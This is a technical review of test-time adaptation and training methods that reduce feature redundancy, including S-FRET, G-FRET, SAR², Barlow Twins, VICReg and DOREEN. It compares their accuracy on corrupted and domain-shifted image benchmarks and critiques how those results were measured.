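On ImageNet-C, S-FRET's gain over re-estimation is small but appears on all 15 corruption types, according to the supplement by You and colleagues. On CIFAR-100-C, S-FRET does better on ten types, worse on four and the same on Gaussian noise. Its largest loss on both CIFAR sets is for contrast, where accuracy falls from 82.02% to 80.68% on CIFAR-10-C and from 48.78% to 46.80% on CIFAR-100-C.

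S-FRET does better when the style of the pictures changes:

| Dataset and network | Source | Re-estimated | Tent | S-FRET | G-FRET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 81.84 | 82.66 | 85.60 | 86.20 | 88.51 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 84.78 | 84.88 | 87.40 | 88.45 | 90.23 |
| OfficeHome, ResNet-18 | 62.01 | 62.03 | 63.24 | 62.62 | 63.81 |
| OfficeHome, ResNet-50 | 67.01 | 66.25 | 67.64 | 67.86 | 69.35 |

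On PACS, S-FRET adds about 3.5 points to re-estimation with either network and slightly outperforms Tent. This is the best evidence that the redundancy loss can help in a network with batch normalisation. But on VLCS and DomainNet, S-FRET improves on the source ResNets by at most 0.6 points.

### Tuning on the test labels

You et al. tuned every method for the highest test accuracy. For S-FRET, they tried 12 learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.05. For G-FRET, they also searched over nine values of a filter setting, nine of a loss weight and six of a second filter setting. Someone deploying a model can't choose settings this way, because the test data have no labels.

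Tuning the learning rate on test accuracy matters most when gains are small. At the lowest learning rate the weights barely move, so S-FRET is nearly the same as re-estimation. Tuning therefore keeps S-FRET from scoring much below re-estimation, even if its loss is useless. Choosing the best of several noisy results also inflates the score. If all 12 learning rates were equally good and the measured accuracies varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of the 12 would be about 0.33 points above the average, which is more than S-FRET's advantage on CIFAR-100-C.

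Every adaptive method in the comparison got the same treatment, so that treatment doesn't obviously favour S-FRET over Tent. But G-FRET had more settings to tune, and it beat Tent by only 0.27 points on CIFAR-100-C and another method, TIPI, by 0.05 points on CIFAR-10-C.

The PACS result is less exposed to this problem because the researchers chose the settings on the art paintings and then applied them to the cartoons, photographs and sketches. On those three styles, S-FRET still beats re-estimation by an average of 3.0 points with ResNet-18 and 3.2 with ResNet-50. Tuning on the four extra corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply would give the corruption benchmarks a similar safeguard.

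### Networks without batch normalisation

The best reason not to dismiss S-FRET is its result on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that uses layer normalisation and so has no batch statistics to re-estimate. You et al. report that S-FRET raised the model's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.83% to 60.36% and improved it on every corruption type. They chose the settings on Gaussian noise, but the average gain on the other 14 types is 20.8 points, so tuning can't explain the improvement.

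Their table for this network has no results for Tent or any other rival. Niu and colleagues provide the missing comparison in an experiment that comes close to an independent check of S-FRET. They minimised their own redundancy score, which subtracts the feature means, on each batch of ImageNet-C images at severity 5:

| Network | Before | Tent | Redundancy loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 31.5 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 43.8 |
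| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 25.1 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.9 | 52.5 | 60.9 |

The baseline in the first row almost certainly uses re-estimated statistics, because the same paper elsewhere reports 18.0% for the unadapted network. The redundancy loss adds 1.4 points to that baseline, close to the 1.5 that S-FRET adds to ResNet-18 on the same benchmark. It adds 18.5 and 22.6 points to the other two networks and beats Tent on both.

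One possible explanation is that the redundancy loss corrects some of the same shifts in activations as re-estimation. The methods that Niu and colleagues propose change only the learned scales and offsets in the normalisation layers, but these changes can compensate for some of the shifts that corruption causes. Re-estimation corrects those shifts directly in a network with batch normalisation. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tent adds 11.1 points to the first network even after re-estimation, so much more improvement was possible than the redundancy loss achieved.

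The large gains may also be specific to corruption. With the same kind of transformer, S-FRET improves accuracy by only 0.7 points on VLCS and 1.2 on DomainNet, even though You and colleagues tuned it separately for each domain.

### Label shift

You and colleagues say that S-FRET can't handle label shift because its loss contains no information about classes. They tested this on versions of CIFAR-100-C in which the most common class has 10 or 100 times as many images as the rarest:

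| Imbalance | Source | Re-estimated | S-FRET | Tent | G-FRET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.01 | 48.30 | 48.53 | 50.79 | 51.06 |
| 10 | 30.39 | 47.14 | 47.47 | 50.12 | 50.23 |
| 100 | 30.13 | 46.07 | 46.62 | 49.80 | 50.27 |

Between the first row and the last, S-FRET drops 1.91 points and re-estimation alone drops 2.23, so S-FRET's advantage grows from 0.23 to 0.55 points. The paper presents S-FRET's drop as evidence of its weakness, but the imbalance doesn't seem to hurt the redundancy loss. The drop more likely comes from the batch statistics, which reflect the common classes more than the rare ones.

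S-FRET could still fail under a more severe label shift than the long-tailed test covers, such as batches that contain only one class.

### One update of G-FRET

G-FRET adds information about classes. It starts from the unscaled overlap matrix $G = Z^\top Z$ and splits it into its diagonal, $G_A$, which You and colleagues call the attention graph, and everything else, $G_R$, the redundancy graph. A graph convolution then combines each graph with the embeddings:

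$$Z_A = Z\,\Lambda_A^{-1/2} G_A \Lambda_A^{-1/2}, \qquad Z_R = Z\,\Lambda_R^{-1/2} G_R \Lambda_R^{-1/2}$$

Here $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_R$ are diagonal matrices that hold the row sums of the two graphs.

In the first formula, each row of $G_A$ has only one nonzero entry, so the row sum equals that entry. Dividing by the row sums therefore turns $G_A$ into the identity matrix, and $Z_A$ is the original embedding *Z*. This means the "attention" predictions are the same as the model's ordinary predictions.

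The second formula replaces each feature with a weighted mixture of the others. With only two overlapping positive features, it swaps them. An image with features (3, 1) becomes (1, 3), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the original. An image with features (2, 2) doesn't change, so its cosine is 1. Under G-FRET, an embedding is more redundant the more closely $Z_R$ resembles $Z$.

An update then combines two losses. The first is contrastive. For an image with embedding *z* and redundancy version $z_R$, it is

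$$L_R = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,c_{own})}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(z,\,c_k)} + e^{\cos(z,\,z_R)}}$$

where $c_k$ is the average embedding of the images that the model assigns to class *k*, and $c_{own}$ is the average for the image's own predicted class. Minimising this loss pulls the image towards its own class average and away from the other averages and from $z_R$.

Suppose there are two classes, and the image has a cosine of 0.9 with its own class average, 0.4 with the other and 0.8 with $z_R$. The loss is 0.92. Reducing the cosine with $z_R$ to 0.3 lowers the loss to 0.77. This effect shrinks with more classes, because the redundancy term becomes a smaller share of the denominator. If the image had a cosine of 0.4 with every other class average and still 0.8 with $z_R$, the redundancy term would make up about 12% of the denominator with ten classes but only 0.15% with 1,000.

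The second loss, $L_P$, applies to the predictions and has two parts. One is the entropy of the ordinary predictions, which Tent also minimises. The other discourages the model from favouring the classes that the prediction from $z_R$ favours. G-FRET adds the two losses, with a weight λ on the second, and takes one gradient step. To limit the damage from wrong predictions, it skips images with the least confident predictions and those whose predicted class doesn't match the nearest class average.

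### Which of G-FRET's losses does the work?

The preprint by You and colleagues tests the four parts of the loss separately with ResNet-18 on OfficeHome. The full method scores 63.81%, compared with 62.01% for the source model and 62.03% for re-estimation alone.

| Part of the loss | Accuracy with only this part | Accuracy without this part |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, class averages | 62.31 | 63.74 |
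| Contrastive, redundancy | 63.12 | 63.28 |
| Entropy of ordinary predictions | 63.16 | 63.24 |
| Avoiding the redundancy predictions | 62.07 | 63.77 |

Removing the entropy part lowers accuracy by 0.57 points, and removing the redundancy part of the contrastive loss lowers it by 0.53. Removing either of the other parts lowers it by less than 0.1. As expected, the entropy part alone performs about as well as Tent, which scores 63.24%.

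This suggests that redundancy reduction contributes something that entropy minimisation doesn't. However, both parts of the contrastive loss are inside one logarithm, so it isn't obvious how to separate them. If the redundancy-only version kept the numerator, it would still pull images towards their predicted classes. The ablation also covers only one dataset, which has no artificial corruption.

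On ImageNet-C, the entropy part can lower accuracy. G-FRET raises ViT-B/16 to 62.50% on average, two points above S-FRET, but on snow it reaches only 41.25%, compared with 61.93% for S-FRET. Tent also did poorly on snow in the experiments by Niu and colleagues, where their transformer scored 19.7% after adapting to it. Entropy minimisation may have begun to collapse in both cases.

### Does accuracy rise because redundancy falls?

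You and colleagues tracked the FRET score and accuracy during adaptation on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. With both of their methods, the score fell steadily while accuracy rose. This fits claim (b), that accuracy rises as redundancy falls during adaptation. They take this to demonstrate that redundancy harms generalisation.

The curves can't show that reducing redundancy improves accuracy. S-FRET minimises the redundancy score directly, so the score would probably fall whether or not accuracy improved as a result. Each gradient step also changes how sparse the features are, how large the activations are and how well the classes separate, and any of these changes could improve accuracy.

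Lower redundancy may be a side effect of successful adaptation rather than its cause. In the transformer that Niu and colleagues monitored, redundancy fell while Tent was improving accuracy, although Tent isn't designed to reduce redundancy.

Tent, which minimises entropy, is more accurate than S-FRET, which minimises redundancy directly, on all three corruption benchmarks with ResNet-18. If redundancy were the main obstacle to accuracy, S-FRET should do better. A fairer test would adapt one copy of a model with each method until both copies had the same redundancy, and then compare their accuracy. Another test would minimise entropy while holding redundancy constant. If accuracy rose as much as it does with ordinary Tent, then Tent would not need to reduce redundancy to improve accuracy.

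### Preventing collapse with SAR²

Niu and colleagues reduce redundancy for a different purpose, which is to stop entropy minimisation from collapsing onto a single class.

Their earlier method, SAR, guards against this in two ways. It ignores images whose predictions have high entropy, and it looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. To do this, it finds a nearby set of weights that makes the loss worse and uses the gradient from there. SAR² adds two penalties:

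$$L = S(x)\,E(x) + \alpha R + \beta I$$

*E* is the entropy of the prediction for an image, and *S* is 1 for images that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. *R* is their redundancy score, computed from class averages instead of single images. The last term, *I*, is a measure of bias they call inequity. It is calculated from the probabilities $p_k$ that the classifier gives to the average of the embeddings:

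$$I = \log K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

With *K* = 1,000 classes, *I* is 0 if the classifier gives every class the same probability and 6.9 if it gives one class a probability of 1.

For each batch, SAR² computes the loss from the current class averages, including those in its feature bank, and updates the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers. The penalties start once at least 100 classes have an average. The weight α is 1,000 divided by the number of features, which makes the redundancy term about 1,000 times the mean squared correlation.

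The ablation used a vision transformer on ImageNet-C at severity 5, in three settings that often cause collapse:

| Version | Images arrive class by class | Corruptions mixed | One image at a time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 58.0 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 57.1 |
| SAR with redundancy penalty | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| SAR with inequity penalty | 63.3 | 58.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| SAR² (both) | 64.6 | 61.2 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

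The redundancy penalty raises accuracy by 5.7 points on its own and by 3.3 points when added to the inequity penalty. However, SAR² uses a learning rate of 0.005 for this network, while SAR uses 0.001, so larger steps may explain part of SAR²'s advantage over SAR.

A second experiment makes that less likely to be the main reason. Niu and colleagues varied only the strength of the redundancy penalty, using a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and images with Gaussian noise. SAR reached 33.1% accuracy. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 34.2% at a strength of 10 to 38.4% at 100 and 41.7% at 1,000, then stayed near 42% up to 10,000. This is better causal evidence than the S-FRET curves because the researchers controlled the penalty. It shows that the penalty helps, but not necessarily by lowering redundancy, especially as their score for this network isn't a correlation across images.

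Reducing redundancy helps most when a model adapts for a long time. Niu and colleagues ran the same type of network through all 15 corruption types without resetting it, with images arriving class by class. The unadapted model averaged 30.6% accuracy. Tent lowered this to 0.4% and SAR to 27.4%, while SAR² raised it to 49.3%.

Redundancy may be more a symptom of collapse than its cause. Inequity rose early in Tent's collapse, well before redundancy did. Penalising either one works about equally well. In a standard setting with shuffled classes, adding the redundancy penalty to Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 47.9% to 60.9%, while adding the inequity penalty instead raised it to 59.3%. Both penalties may work mainly by keeping the classes apart.

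Adapting a model takes more than preventing collapse, though. *CAMA* (2026), a method for models that match images with text, combines a term that prevents collapse with one that makes predictions confident but varied. Without the second term, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 65.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.9% to 16.4% on ImageNet-C. The redundancy loss must also do more than prevent collapse, since it improved Niu and colleagues' transformer by 22.6 points even when there was no entropy term to cause collapse.

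### Removing correlations or correcting them

Independent tests of S-FRET and G-FRET are hard to find. *Tempora* (2026) compares nine adaptation methods on ImageNet-C, using a ResNet-50 and each method's default settings. Such a comparison would avoid tuning on test labels, but neither FRET method is among the nine.

*MixTTA* (2026) takes a rival approach to correlated features. It measures how much channel covariances differ between test and source images after each normalisation layer. It then extends those layers with a small learned matrix that mixes the channels using only off-diagonal corrections. Another constraint stops a single direction from dominating, which would be an extreme form of redundancy. The paper reports much less collapse when classes are unbalanced, corruptions are mixed or images arrive one at a time.

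S-FRET keeps reducing the correlation between features even when they were already correlated on clean images, while MixTTA's distance measure, like the original theorem behind the FRET bound, favours the correlations that the classifier learned to use.

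## Does training for decorrelated features make models more robust?

There is no good evidence that training for decorrelated features makes models more robust to corruption. It can make a network far more accurate on clean images, but no study seems to have tested its effect on corrupted images with everything else held constant. The best evidence that it helps comes from distribution shifts in which a misleading cue, such as colour, no longer predicts the label.

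### The Barlow Twins loss

The best-known method of this kind is self-supervised, so it trains on images without labels. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, took the idea from Horace Barlow's work on redundancy in the brain. Their method makes two altered copies of every image in a batch, using random cropping, flipping, colour changes and blurring, and passes both copies through the same network. It then builds a matrix *C*, in which $C_{ij}$ is the correlation across the batch between output *i* on the first copies and output *j* on the second copies. The loss is

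$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum pushes the diagonal entries towards 1. A diagonal entry reaches 1 only if the output rises and falls in the same way on both sets of copies, so the network learns to ignore the alterations. The second sum pushes the other entries towards 0, which decorrelates the outputs.

Suppose a network has two outputs, and their cross-correlation matrix has diagonal entries of 0.9 and 0.8 and off-diagonal entries of 0.3 and 0.2. The squared differences between the diagonal entries and 1 sum to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the squared off-diagonal entries sum to 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Zbontar and colleagues set λ, the weight on the off-diagonal sum, to 0.005, so that sum adds only 0.00065 to the loss. But their network has 8,192 outputs, so there are 8,191 off-diagonal entries for every diagonal one, which makes up for the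 small weight.

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, divide the work among three terms:

$$L = 25\, s(Z, Z') + 25\, [v(Z) + v(Z')] + c(Z) + c(Z')$$

*Z* and *Z′* are the output vectors for the two sets of copies. The invariance term *s* is the average squared distance between the two vectors for the same image. The variance term *v* penalises any dimension whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1. The covariance term *c* is the sum of the squared covariances between different dimensions, divided by the number of dimensions.

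VICReg decorrelates the outputs within each set of copies, whereas Barlow Twins compares outputs across the two sets. VICReg needs the variance term because covariances, unlike correlations, depend on scale. Halving every output would divide the covariance term by 16 and the invariance term by 4, so without a lower limit on the variance, the outputs could shrink to zero.

### The projector

Both methods put a second network, the projector, on top of the main one and apply the loss to the projector's outputs rather than directly to the embedding. After training, they discard the projector and keep the main network, a ResNet-50 whose embedding has 2,048 features. Those features can be correlated even if the projector's outputs are not, although Bardes and colleagues found that decorrelating the outputs also decorrelates the features to some extent.

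Zollikofer and colleagues varied the number of projector layers on CIFAR-10 and found that deeper projectors left less linear and non-linear redundancy in the embedding, although the average absolute covariance showed no clear trend. Two models trained with the same penalty can therefore differ in redundancy because their projectors, which are discarded after training, had different depths.

### What the penalty does on clean images

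Removing one term from the loss shows its effect, because the rest of the training stays the same. These are accuracies on clean ImageNet images, in percent, from the papers that introduced the two methods:

| Training method | Without decorrelation | With decorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 57.3 | 71.4 |
| VICReg | 57.5 | 68.6 |
| BYOL with a variance term | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| SimSiam with a variance term | 68.1 | 67.6 |

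Decorrelation adds 11 to 14 points to the methods designed around it, which have nothing else to stop their outputs from becoming copies of one another. BYOL and SimSiam keep their outputs informative in other ways, such as training one copy of the network to predict the output of another, and adding the covariance term makes them slightly worse. The large gains therefore seem to come from preventing a failure that other methods already avoid.

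In supervised training, features must already be informative to predict the labels. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) introduced DeCov, a penalty that decorrelates hidden units. Applied to 64 hidden units of a small supervised network, it raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images by about 4.5 points over no regularisation. Adding dropout did not significantly improve accuracy further.

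### Removing higher-order redundancy

Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise only pairwise correlations. SSLPM, the method of Zollikofer and colleagues, also penalises features that depend on several others jointly. It hides a random half of the projector's outputs from a predictor, and the main network minimises the Barlow Twins invariance term minus λ times the prediction error.

Zollikofer and colleagues tried predictors of different power. The accuracies below, in percent, are for clean images:

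| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 34.1 | 50.8 |
| Linear, solved exactly (ridge regression) | 92.7 | 70.5 | 79.2 |
| Linear, trained by gradient descent | 90.4 | 67.7 | 76.2 |
| Three-layer neural network | 86.7 | 47.7 | 64.3 |

The three-layer predictor gave the worst results of the three, although it is the only one that can detect non-linear dependence. This doesn't prove that removing non-linear redundancy is harmful, because the deeper predictors also removed less redundancy from the embedding. They may have been harder to train against.

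On CIFAR-10, the linear predictor trained by gradient descent produced the least redundant embedding by all three measures but was 2.3 points less accurate than ridge regression. With ridge regression, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell sharply once the penalty weight λ exceeded 0.25, as the penalty began to overwhelm the invariance term.

### Tests on corrupted images

In *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023) compared six self-supervised methods on ImageNet-C. They froze each ResNet-50, trained a new classifier on clean images and averaged its error over 19 corruption types. Barlow Twins and BYOL both had 28.2% error on clean images and 73.8% on corrupted ones. SwAV, which groups images into clusters and has no decorrelation term, had a higher error on clean images (29.5%) but a lower error on corrupted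 ones (70.5%).

The tie between Barlow Twins and BYOL controls for clean accuracy, but not for training length or batch size. Barlow Twins was trained for 300 epochs with batches of 2,048 images, and BYOL for 200 epochs with batches of 4,096. BYOL is also an imperfect control because its embeddings can have low redundancy without an explicit penalty, as Zollikofer and colleagues found.

The same study's figure of 76.7 for a supervised ResNet-50 is an mCE, which is relative to AlexNet's errors, while its figures for the self-supervised networks seem to be plain error rates. Comparing them directly makes the self-supervised networks look more robust. AlexNet's error on the brightness corruption is about 56%, so if the 46 reported for Barlow Twins on brightness were relative to that, its plain error would be 26%, which is lower than its error on clean images. The supervised network's plain error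 is about 61% on the 15 standard corruption types, so it is probably more robust than the self-supervised networks.

Taghanaki, Gholami and colleagues (2022), in *Counterbalancing Teacher*, kept more of the training constant. They trained SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins for 1,000 epochs with the same batch size on two architectures. These are the average errors in percent on corrupted images:

| Test set and network | SimCLR | BYOL | Barlow Twins |
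|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, AllConvNet, frozen | 58.8 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet, frozen | 58.2 | 53.3 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C, AllConvNet, frozen | 82.9 | 91.2 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, WideResNet, frozen | 84.1 | 83.4 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10-C, AllConvNet, fine-tuned | 30.9 | 34.1 | 34.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet, fine-tuned | 23.1 | 26.0 | 25.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C, AllConvNet, fine-tuned | 57.5 | 63.8 | 60.1 |
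| CIFAR-100-C, WideResNet, fine-tuned | 57.6 | 56.4 | 55.9 |

Barlow Twins has the lowest error in two of the eight rows and the highest in three. The comparison doesn't adjust for clean accuracy, and the methods differ in much more than the decorrelation term.

Barlow Twins was also not unusually robust in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022), which tested models on images with distorted brightness or shuffled parts. Averaged over five datasets, Barlow Twins lost 34.7% of its original accuracy. Self-supervised methods without decorrelation lost between 32.8% and 36.5%, and two supervised networks lost about 40%. The models were trained with different recipes, so the gap between supervised and self-supervised networks could be due to augmentations such as blurring and colour changes, which resemble some of the test corruptions.

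Self-supervision can also improve robustness without decorrelation. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to predict both an image's label and how far the image had been rotated. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 72.3% to 76.9%.

### Two penalties that resemble decorrelation

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* includes one well-controlled experiment that added a small uniformity term to the supervised training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This term spreads the embeddings of different images more evenly over a sphere, but it isn't a decorrelation penalty.

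| Training | Clean | Brightness distorted | Pixels shuffled within patches | Patches shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 72.9 | 37.9 | 39.7 |
| Uniformity encouraged | 94.2 | 74.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 |
| Uniformity discouraged | 94.6 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 37.9 |

The architecture and clean accuracy were almost constant, so the gains of 1.6 to 4.6 points probably come from the term itself. Embeddings spread evenly over a sphere have uncorrelated features, but so do some uneven arrangements. For example, if a quarter of the embeddings are at each of the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two features are uncorrelated even though the embeddings occupy only four points. A decorrelation penalty might therefore not have the same benefit.

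*Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports better robustness on ImageNet-C when a network's weight vectors are kept close to perpendicular. But perpendicular weights can still produce correlated features. For example, if two independent inputs have variances of 3 and 1, their sum and difference use perpendicular weights but have a correlation of 0.5.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the decorrelation penalty on accuracy on corrupted images. Zollikofer and colleagues already have suitable networks, since they varied the strength of the penalty in Barlow Twins. Testing those networks on CIFAR-10-C and comparing each with the accuracy expected from its clean score would isolate that effect. Networks trained without the penalty would be of little use, because their clean accuracy is about 15 points lower.

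### Reweighting images to make features independent

Another approach weights the training images differently instead of changing the features. Suppose a training set has 40 dogs on grass, 10 dogs on sand, 10 cats on grass and 40 cats on sand. The correlation between "dog" and "grass" is 0.6. If each image of a rare combination counts four times, all four combinations have equal weight and the correlation is zero. Grass then no longer helps a classifier predict "dog".

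StableNet, the method in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), learns weights for the training images that reduce the dependence between a deep network's features. To remove non-linear dependence too, it passes each feature through random cosine functions and chooses weights that decorrelate the outputs. It then trains the classifier on the weighted images. A single batch is too small to represent the whole training set, so the method also stores features and weights from earlier batches.

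*Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) cites a proof that independent features guarantee stable least-squares regression and binary classification under mild conditions. But reweighting the training examples makes features independent only in the weighted training data, and they can still be correlated in foggy test images. Reweighting also gives rare combinations of features more influence, which could itself improve accuracy under shift. So if a reweighted model is more accurate than an ordinarily trained one with the same architecture and augmentations, independence may not be the reason.

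### Feature contamination

A network can also fail under shift when everything it learns from is already independent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer. Each input is a sum of many components at right angles to one another (Zhang and colleagues call these components "features", but they belong to the input rather than the embedding):

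$$x = \sum_{j \in core} y\, z_j m_j + \sum_{j \in background} z_j m_j$$

Here *y* is the label, which is 1 or −1, $m_j$ is the direction of component *j*, and $z_j$ is its strength. The strengths are independent and lie between 0 and 1 in training. The core components change sign with the label and are enough to predict it perfectly. The background components are unrelated to the label, so they don't help the network predict it. At test time, only the background strengths change, and they lie between −1 and 0.

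The network learns the background anyway, because of its ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and training changes its weights only on examples for which it is active. Early in training, many units become active mostly for one class. Suppose a unit is active for a share *p* of the examples in its own class and a share *q* of those in the other. If its activity doesn't depend on the strength of any single component, and the average strength is μ, each training step changes its weights roughly in proportion to

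$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,\mu \;\text{ for core components}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)\,\mu \;\text{ for background components}$$

With *p* = 0.95, *q* = 0.05 and μ = 0.5, the unit learns the background almost as fast as the core (0.225 versus 0.25). In a linear network, every unit learns from every example, so *p* and *q* are both 1 and the background updates cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that contamination doesn't occur in this case.

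Contamination does little harm until the background changes. If the core contributes 1 to a unit's input and the background contributes 0.6, the total is 1.6. If the background contribution falls to −1.2, the total is −0.2, so the unit outputs zero and the useful information from the core is lost. In the theorem, the training error becomes negligible, but the error on shifted data does not.

Decorrelating the embedding doesn't solve this problem, because a feature can be contaminated with background signal without being correlated with other features. For example, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be core signals and $b_1$ and $b_2$ be background signals, all independent with a variance of 1. The features $c_1 + b_1$ and $c_2 + b_2$ are uncorrelated, so a decorrelation penalty would leave them as they are, even though half of each feature's variance comes from the background.

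The penalty can even remove core signal, because features can be correlated through shared signal as well as shared noise. The features $c_1 + b_1$ and $c_1 + b_2$ have a correlation of 0.5, all of it from the core signal $c_1$. Removing $c_1$ from one of them would reduce this correlation.

The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the embeddings of CLIP, which is unusually robust to natural shifts. The copies did about as well as CLIP on ordinary test data but kept only about half of its robustness advantage on shifted versions of ImageNet. Their units were also active mostly for a few classes, as the theory predicts. This fits Leavitt and Morcos's earlier finding that networks with less class-selective features did better on corrupted images. Neither experiment shows that contamination was the cause.

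A possible remedy is to restrict training to the directions of the core components. Zhang and colleagues say that finding those directions without knowing them in advance is an open problem.

### Learning more varied features

Research on rich feature learning starts from a different problem, which is that networks tend to stop at the easiest cue. If colour predicts the label well enough in training, a network may never learn shape, and it then fails when the colours change. Leng, Chen and colleagues, in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (2026), address this with a method called DOREEN:

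1. Two networks with the same architecture train on the same labelled images. A shared penalty discourages similar features, both within each network and between the two.
2. The method joins the two embeddings into one and freezes them.
3. A new classifier trains on the joint embedding, using an algorithm such as V-REx, which favours cues that work equally well in several training environments.

The penalty uses the determinant of a matrix of similarities between features. For two features with a similarity of *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0 for identical features and 1 for completely different ones. (The paper's formula adds the determinant to a loss that training minimises, which would reward duplicates, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

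Leng and colleagues tested the method on three versions of ColoredMNIST, a two-class digit task in which colour is a misleading cue. The accuracies under shift below, in percent, all use V-REx for the final classifier:

| Training of the features | Colour is the stronger cue | Shape is the stronger cue | Colour is an extremely strong cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 66.0 | 81.2 | 49.0 |
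| Two ordinary networks, joined | 65.4 | 82.5 | 51.5 |
| One network with a diversity penalty | 68.8 | 85.1 | 55.3 |
| DOREEN | 69.6 | 85.6 | 56.7 |

DOREEN beats two ordinary networks by 3 to 5 points, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more features. A single network trained with WLD-Reg, an earlier diversity penalty, does nearly as well. This is the strongest evidence that discouraging overlap during training can help under some shifts.

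The gains depend heavily on the final classifier. When an ordinary classifier replaced V-REx in the first version of the task, DOREEN's accuracy was 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The embedding contained information about shape, but the classifier still relied on colour. Training for varied features can add useful features to an embedding, but it doesn't remove the misleading ones.

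On real photographs, the improvements are smaller or less certain. Combined with V-REx, DOREEN raised accuracy from 71.6% to 78.0% on tissue images from new hospitals, but results for both methods varied by about seven points between runs. On satellite images, accuracy in the lowest-scoring region rose from 33.1% to 34.6%.

Leng and colleagues did not test their method on corrupted images, and it would be hard to apply to them. V-REx needs training data from several environments to identify which cues are stable. The standard corruption benchmarks provide only clean training images, which don't show which features will remain useful under fog or noise.
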